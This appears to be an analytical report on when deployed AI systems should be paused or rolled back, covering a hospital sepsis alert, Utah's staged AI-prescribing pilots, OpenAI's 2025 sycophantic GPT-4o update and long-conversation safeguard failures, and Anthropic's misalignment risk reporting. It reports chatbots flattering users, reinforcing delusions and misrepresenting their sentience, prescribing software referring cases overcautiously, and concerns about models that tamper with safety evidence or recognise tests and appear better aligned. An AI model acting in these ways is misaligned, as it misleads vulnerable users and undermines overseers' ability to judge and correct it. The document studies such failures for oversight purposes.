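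These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main requirements to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The monitoring and reporting duties are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were also postponed. In practice, the duties will presumably start on the same dates. Europe's medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

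Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An old sepsis model could therefore stay in use after August 2028, and its hospital would not have the Act's duty to suspend it. The exemption also gives providers some reason to leave an old model unchanged, which is a drawback if a newer version would perform better.

### The cost of switching off

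Patients lose whatever benefit the alert gave them. The benefit of sepsis alerts in general may be large. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that with another system, TREWS, deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they did not. That comparison may overstate the software's benefit, since wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways.

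Michigan probably gave up much less. In the pre-pandemic evaluation, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is about four a week and one for every 38 hospitalizations in which it raised an alert. Some of the 183 might not have benefited from the warning. In April 2020, each alert also took up a nurse's time when wards were full of seriously ill people. If an alert takes five minutes to check, 57 alerts a day use nearly five hours of nursing time. Switching the alert off seems reasonable, though it would have been much harder to justify if the model had caught most cases early.

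The committee could also have raised the alert threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's statement that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. The change would have eased the load within a day, but the model was already missing two thirds of cases at a threshold of 6. Raising the threshold just because staff are overwhelmed also resembles what happened to the temperature alarm at Bhopal. To justify it, the hospital would need recent data on the cases the higher threshold would miss.

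Hospitals can come to depend on even a weak alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently and compare them, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for clinical care. During a pause, the software can keep calculating scores without showing them. Doctors then treat patients as they would have without the alert, so it can neither prevent the cases it predicts nor prompt the tests that seem to confirm them. A hospital that has switched off its alert for a month can therefore measure the alert's accuracy more reliably than one that has kept it on, and can use the result to decide whether to resume.

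## AI prescribing in Utah: oversight that loosens with the patient count

In Utah, doctors at first check every prescription written by AI software, then check less as the number of patients grows. Michigan's committee restricted a system by switching off a sepsis alert that was already in routine use. Utah's thresholds instead reduce oversight, so the dangerous mistake is to cross one too early.

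In the newest pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, an app from Nolla Health scans a patient's face, asks about medical history and selects an acne treatment. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but two state agencies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, can agree not to enforce such rules against one company for a limited time.

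### Nolla's envelope and stages

The software operates within narrow limits. It can choose among only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot accepts adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, explains that patients who do not improve go to one of the company's clinicians.

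The law firm Holland & Knight summarized Nolla's agreement with the state in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In the first stage, two physicians review every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the software sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacist and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the last stage, they review a sample of at least 10%.

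The first stage covers 100 patients, and the second runs to about the 500th patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the later reviews as daily, followed by a weekly sample, but HealthDay describes them as weekly, followed by a monthly sample.

To move forward, the pilot must meet two requirements besides the patient count, according to Holland & Knight. The software's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and the software must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should be referred to a physician. The Office must then approve the change.

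### The earlier renewal pilots

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing existing prescriptions in Utah for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. Its software may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires the software to refer a patient to a doctor if information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication from the drug, or if the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no values for these thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

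The agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum. As worded, it might have let the first stage end after 250 patients, whatever the doctors found. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since closed that gap, at least in its public guidance. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each change of stage needs the Office's approval, and missing a benchmark stops the advance.

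A later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets explicit pass marks, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's software must also refer anyone with signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

| | Nolla | Doctronic, as signed | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each case first | 100 patients | 250 patients | 250 requests |
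| Doctors review each case afterwards | Up to about the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Final stage | Sample of at least 10% | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | 95%, with no missed hard stop | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% |

### What a clean record can show

If the physicians find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no serious errors in 100 patients is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%. For larger numbers of cases, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

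| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit if reviewers notice half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |

Proceeding when the rate could still be 3% may be reasonable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

The ban on missed hard stops is weaker than it looks, because only ineligible patients can test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients are ineligible (an invented figure) and the software catches all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients. The number of ineligible patients is the right measure of exposure, much as closures were a better measure than miles for Waymo.

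Luck also affects the 95% target. If doctors would disagree with 8% of the software's prescriptions in the long run, it still has an 18% chance of passing, with five or fewer disagreements in 100. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations before the pilot. At exactly 96%, it would have a 21% chance of failing.

The same arithmetic supports a change that the Office made to Doctronic's first stage. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Suppose blood thinners form one group and make up 2% of renewals. Under the old rule, the first 250 cases would have included about five of them, and if all five were free of errors, the error rate could still be as high as 45%. Under the new rule, 250 renewals without an error would lower that limit to 1.2%. One weakness is that the new rule counts prescriptions,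 whereas the agreement counted patients. A patient with four prescriptions counts four times, although one wrong answer about their health could cause errors in all four.

### Reviewers, later patients and new versions

A clean record also means little unless the reviewers notice errors. A doctor who has approved hundreds of similar acne prescriptions may start to skim. Even a careful doctor cannot catch some errors, such as a prescription for a patient who did not tell the app she was pregnant, because the doctor sees only what the app recorded. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and weighs the advantages against the fact that doctors often renew prescriptions with little information.

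A company could test its reviewers by adding fictitious cases with known errors to the ones they review. Nolla could also compare its two physicians' decisions, if they decide separately. If the physicians agree with each other only 90% of the time but with the software 95% of the time, they may be deferring to it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish quarterly how often doctors disagree with the AI and with each other, along with the results behind each change of stage.

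The reviewers' independence also matters. Fadul, Nolla's adviser, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, and his company benefits if they agree with its software. As a check, a physician chosen by the state's medical board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay.

Even perfect reviews cover only the patients seen so far. Later patients may differ, as Michigan's did when the pandemic arrived, and the software may change. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes to train the AI. Its stages include no rule that restarts the count after an update, so 250 cases handled by one version could help loosen oversight of the next.

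### Sampling and the way back

Once doctors check only a sample, they take longer to find errors. If a type of error occurs in 1% of cases, a weekly sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, the chance of finding one falls to 22%. On average, one error in ten reaches a reviewer with a 10% random sample, and one in twenty with Doctronic's minimum of 5%. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which is faster than waiting for a sample review but covers only harm that somebody has recognized.

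Missing data keeps doctors checking everything in the first stage, but in the last stage it leaves nobody with a reason to bring them back.

The conditions for stopping a pilot or returning it to an earlier stage are much vaguer than those for advancing it. The Office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations, the Office can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But no error rate automatically stops the pilot or returns it to an earlier stage. Holland & Knight's description of Nolla's stages likewise gives figures only for advancing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants for a protocol for "phase rollback" if indicators worsen or patients come to harm, so Nolla presumably proposed one.

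A numerical rule would be fairly easy to write. For example, six or more disagreements in a sample of 50 could mean that Nolla's prescriptions again need approval before issue. If the true disagreement rate were 5%, about 4% of samples would trigger the rule by chance. If the rate had risen to 15%, a single sample would have a 78% chance of triggering it. Serious errors would need a stricter limit, perhaps a single case.

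The firmest limit in the agreements is that a pilot ends after 12 months unless the Office extends it, which it can do twice. This limit applies even if nobody has noticed a problem, but a dangerous system could run for most of a year before it ends.

### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's results after five months are less favorable than Nolla's pre-pilot figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, but the Office welcomed that caution in a new system.

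An agreement rate of 91% would fail both Nolla's test and Legion's. In the other 9% of renewals, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so the disagreements don't mean those renewals were dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that in the first months the company rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate, and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to defeat the safeguards found potential vulnerabilities.

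The results support the Office's decision to keep the pilot in its first stage that spring. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information on about 65 of them. In the first stage, doctors approve each renewal in advance, so they can ask for that information. In the last stage, all 65 would go to the pharmacy without that approval, and a 10% sample would include only six or seven of them.

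### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend it. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who renew without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reported that the board's chair, Alan Smith, was particularly concerned about blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding.

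The next day, the state refused to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before that changed. This was a fair reason not to suspend the first stage, but it put off answering the board's objection, which applies mainly to the later stages. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, one of them for irregular heartbeat. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval.

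The case for releasing such software in stages is that doctors can collect evidence from real patients while they can still stop a bad prescription. Acne is a sensible place to try it. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, called it "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), and Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit, so some of its users might otherwise go untreated. Doctronic's drugs are riskier, but missing a dose can also be harmful, and state officials told Fortune (2026) that the renewal pilot is meant to prevent lapses in medication.

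John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards for practising medicine on its own. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook, and TechTarget reports that he wants a licensing system for AI. Federal law is a separate problem, since Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic regards its software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

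Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Nolla's current pilot includes neither teenagers nor contraceptives, but Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Even a perfect record of prescribing acne creams to adults would be a poor reason to skip the first stage for these new uses.

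## ChatGPT: a withdrawn update and safeguards that weakened in long conversations

Unlike Nolla's acne software, ChatGPT accepts almost any request, so OpenAI can test only a tiny share of what people will ask. OpenAI approves each model on the assumption that its test conversations resemble real ones closely enough. In 2025 that assumption failed twice, first with an update that flattered users and then with safeguards that weakened as conversations grew longer.

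### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which score replies so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

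The update generally did well in automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

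The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the new signal had trained the model to earn. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI describes no rule for how much doubt among them should have stopped the launch.

The update also broke a written requirement. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. In UL 4600's terms, the requirement was a claim without an indicator. A fairly simple indicator would have been how often the model praised obviously bad plans, measured on a few hundred written for the test.

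OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that many users were also complaining publicly that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

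OpenAI could respond quickly because it still had a working earlier version. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollout took only two days. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 1% of users for a week, those 5 million people would probably have raised the same complaints.

OpenAI then committed to treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can measure them only roughly and A/B test results are good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It did not publish what test score or how many worried testers would block a launch.

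### Short tests and long conversations

In its first statement on the update, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Four months later, it acknowledged a similar problem with its self-harm safeguards, which had weakened in long conversations.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him for months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (2025). The same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide,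 but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI describes short exchanges as common, which gives some support to the assumption that short tests represent real use. Such tests may predict the average conversation well, but a rare, serious fault can fail to show up in an average, just as Waymo's failures in construction zones did not show up in its crash record. The use of ChatGPT had also changed. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

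Independent studies have since found that risk builds up over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various psychological vulnerabilities, and found that risk typically accumulated over several turns instead of appearing in one catastrophic reply. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, and warned that replies that are harmless on their own can together form a harmful pattern.

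*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations in which chatbots reinforced users' false beliefs. Every participant's chatbot professed romantic or strong platonic affection and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such claims were about twice as long as those without. The claims may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also has more messages in which a claim can appear. The sample was not representative, so it cannot be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are.

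The problem persists in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026), published in August, built a test from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It found that current chatbots still behave in ways characteristic of those spirals.

The best figures on frequency come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which warns that such rare events are hard to measure.

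| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are small shares of a very large number. The Decoder converts the first two into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

### Triggers for intervention

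OpenAI has introduced several interventions since the summer of 2025, including routing and parental notices (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025) and safety notes (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Signs of acute distress | Software moves the conversation to a model that reasons for longer, whichever model the user chose |
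| A very long session | ChatGPT suggests a break |
| Acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent receives a notification |
| A plan to harm other people | A small team reviews the conversation and may ban the user or, if the threat is imminent, tell the police |
| Signs of serious risk in an earlier conversation | Software writes a short note that later conversations can draw on for a limited time |

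OpenAI's descriptions of these measures include no numerical thresholds, so it is unclear how long a "very long" session is. OpenAI did say in August 2025 that its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how severe the content was, and that it was adjusting their thresholds. OpenAI also says people can appeal a ban, which is a kind of return condition.

A threshold for single messages would miss the gradual build-up that the independent studies found. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 and intervenes at 0.8. A user whose messages all score 0.5 would never trigger it. The CUSUM method suggested for sepsis alerts would work better. The software could subtract 0.3 from each score, add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and intervene when the total passes 1.5. The same user would then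 trigger it at the eighth message. An ordinary message that scores 0.1 would lower the total.

*TherapyProbe* (2026) recommends something similar across whole sessions, because a chatbot can come to treat repeated signs of crisis as routine. It also suggests a lower threshold for users with a history of risk. OpenAI's safety notes partly serve this purpose by carrying information from one conversation to the next.

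### Later models in long conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In May 2026, it reported that further changes had increased the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The May tests, which OpenAI built around risks that become clear only gradually, must have been harder, because a score of 95% cannot rise by half. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

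OpenAI's system cards, which describe its testing of each model, now include simulated long conversations. Another program plays a difficult user and responds to the model's replies, and OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its safety policies. The table shows the self-harm scores from the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

| Model | May card | August card |
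|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.842 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 0.901 |

The score for GPT-5.3 Instant fell by more than 0.1 between the two cards. OpenAI changes its tests and grading over time and warns against comparing scores from different cards. Changing the tests is reasonable for research, but a fixed limit such as 0.95 would then be stricter in one card than in another. Anyone who sets such a limit would need to keep an unchanged version of the test.

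In the May card, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. But the share of replies that broke the policy had risen from 2.4% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 7.6% with GPT-5.3 Instant and 8.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant. A comparison with a fixed baseline, like Denney and Pai's risk ratio, would show this increase.

The August result was a clearer warning because the share of replies that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% with the June update to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. If violations were independent, the chance of ten replies in a row without one would have fallen from 71% to 35%. Violations probably cluster, so both chances are likely to be higher. The conversations were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

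OpenAI launched the model anyway. It reported that online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The launch is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let other evidence block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its defence, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on the same test, and data from enough real users is better evidence than data from simulated ones.

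OpenAI did not say how large the online experiments were. Suppose one covered 100,000 messages, and 0.05% of them, or 50, showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If the failure rate on such messages tripled from 1% to 3%, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With 10 million messages, the number would rise from 50 to 150, which would be obvious.

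In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, its most capable model at the time, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three types of simulated conversation: mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also begun to test more directly whether its evaluations represent real use. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the share after launch. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of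 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, before the July launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies. The flattery of April 2025 was so common that the method would probably have revealed it too, if anyone had thought to count it.

The method is less suited to conversations that deteriorate gradually. It replaces only one reply, so it cannot show how a more flattering model might have changed the user's earlier messages, which were responses to the old model. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments, which is some evidence that the simplification does little harm on average. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages,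 and past conversations may be a poor guide after a major change to the product or a world event.

OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so a launch also needs monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

### Candidate limits for a general chatbot

An operating envelope for ChatGPT could specify measurable properties of a conversation and require more caution when they fall outside the range OpenAI has tested, since it cannot list every permitted request. The table compares five candidate properties.

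| Boundary | Can OpenAI measure it? | Does testing support a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Exactly | Partly, but the decline differs between models |
| Topic | Roughly, with classifiers | Partly, since OpenAI reports many results by topic |
| User's age | Only if known or predicted | Yes, for stricter rules under 18 |
| Signs of distress | Roughly | Partly, since experts disagree about good replies |
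| Available tools | Exactly | Yes, if OpenAI tests each combination it offers |

Conversation length is easy to measure, and OpenAI could set a limit by choosing a maximum failure rate and testing at what length the model exceeds it. As with the trucks in heavy snow, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 conversations of a given length without a failure. Each release would need new tests, because in OpenAI's tests the October 2025 model was more reliable in long conversations than its predecessor. Length alone is a poor trigger, though, because it could flag a novelist who exchanges 200 harmless messages about a plot and miss someone who is in danger by the third message.

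Topic and distress are closer to the actual risk but harder to detect. *TherapyProbe* describes chatbots that recognize a direct statement of suicidal intent but miss the risk when someone wonders whether anybody would notice if they disappeared. Mental health clinicians also disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked them whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

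The evidence supports specific precautions for users under 18 better than a general ban. In the August card's tests for this age group, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm but only 0.808 on eating disorders. Those scores favour extra protection for teenagers who ask about dieting, although the software must first identify them as teenagers.

Tools are the closest equivalent to a road type in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), because OpenAI decides which ones a model can use. In September 2026 it launched "dots", agents that run continuously and can handle a user's email. Before the launch, it repeated some of its alignment tests with different time budgets. OpenAI can remove a tool to limit what a model can do without ending the conversation, but this doesn't help a person in distress who uses only text.

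The most useful limit would probably combine signs of distress with conversation length. Software could intervene at weaker signs of distress in a long conversation than in a short one, because the model's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI would have to test the two measures together, since separate results for each do not show how they interact.

### Wrong interruptions, privacy and lost help

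Any detector of rare events will flag many people wrongly. Suppose one catches 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 of every million users show such signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them along with nearly 10,000 others. Only 12% of its alarms are correct, the same share as for Michigan's sepsis alert. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users, so the detector would wrongly flag about 9 million people a week.

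That error rate may be acceptable if the response is a switch to a more careful model, but it would be terrible if the response were a call to the police. In OpenAI's internal tests, people showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the safety notes, which is some evidence that its mild measures do little harm to ordinary users. OpenAI admits that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards cause some friction for harmless users, and it lets them retry on a less capable model. That would be a bad remedy for someone in crisis, who needs the more reliable model.

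The privacy objection is stronger, because detecting a pattern across conversations requires keeping notes on people's mental state. OpenAI says the notes are narrow in scope, kept for a limited time, and used only for serious safety concerns. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone who was never at risk. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. In February 2026, it announced a less intrusive option that lets an adult user choose a contact, who may receive a notification if the user seems to need support.

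Ending a conversation can also take help away from a user. Someone who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else awake to talk to, and could be left worse off. That is a good reason to change the model's behaviour while the conversation continues, and *AI Psychosis* found in its experiments that responding to the user's current state can reduce the amplification of delusional language. Suddenly withdrawing a whole model could also distress the people most attached to it. Many participants in the study of delusional spirals feared that someone would erase their "unique" or "conscious" chatbot. A developer should therefore prepare support for those users before it needs to withdraw a model.

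## Frontier developers: risk assessments whose assumptions can lapse

AI has not caused a catastrophe, so OpenAI cannot estimate that risk by counting past cases, as it can with bad replies from ChatGPT. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, therefore base their argument that the risk is low on assumptions about what the models can do, how they behave, and how well staff and software monitor them.

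### A judgement that depends on limited capability

The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, covers the models the company had on July 15, 2026. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic worries mainly about the models its own staff use, because these could influence their successors' training or tamper with safety evidence. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

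METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

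If limited capability is the main reason to accept the rating, capability is the design assumption to monitor. Although a rating based on strong safeguards might still hold for a better model, this one has to be reopened even if the new model behaves just as well in tests.

The review appeared 97 days after the date the report covers. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one stronger internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that "Model 3" was finished in August or September and "Model 4" in September or October. METR therefore agreed with a judgement about models that were no longer Anthropic's best.

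Capability can be at least partly measured. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on their largely software-based tasks. At that rate it grows by a factor of 1.85 in 97 days. If the judgement had to be reopened whenever the horizon grew by half, it would need a review about every two months. The horizon doesn't measure a model's ability to sabotage anything, so its growth could serve only as a prompt for a closer look.

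According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that its low estimate of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This scope is like an operating envelope defined by capability instead of weather. For the later model Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote a new report that put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

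### What Anthropic publishes about each assumption

The misalignment argument in the August report consists of eight claims. The table groups them and adds an assumption about AI research from elsewhere in the report. The table's last two columns are based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary policy that governs these reports.

| Assumption | Signal | Limit | Response |
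|---|---|---|---|
| Models lack strong hidden capabilities | Capability tests | No number | New analysis if a model is significantly more capable or risky |
| Known misalignment does little expected harm | Alignment tests and monitoring | No number | Same as above |
| Models have no severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, or it would do little harm | Alignment tests and experience with earlier models | No number | Same as above |
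| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Tests of the monitoring | No number | Report noteworthy changes, usually in the next risk report |
| The list of threats is complete enough | Criticism from staff and outsiders | None | Reconsider in the next risk report |
| Nobody has deliberately trained a model to be harmful | Planned logs of all critical development work | None | None specific to this claim |
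| AI is not dramatically speeding up AI research | Trend in benchmark scores | Twice the earlier rate of progress | Outside review or delay, under further conditions |

Only the assumption about AI research has a numerical limit. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Whether a new analysis is due therefore depends mostly on what counts as a "significantly" higher risk. For internal models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis, starting when it determines that the risk is significantly higher. If it takes three months to reach that conclusion, it can still meet the deadline.

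The claim about undetected misalignment also shares a weakness with the imaginary car's sensors. Anthropic gives four reasons why severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely". That step is sound only if a single cause wouldn't undermine all four. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, tests could make both earlier and current models look better aligned than they are.

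### A threshold reached by expectation

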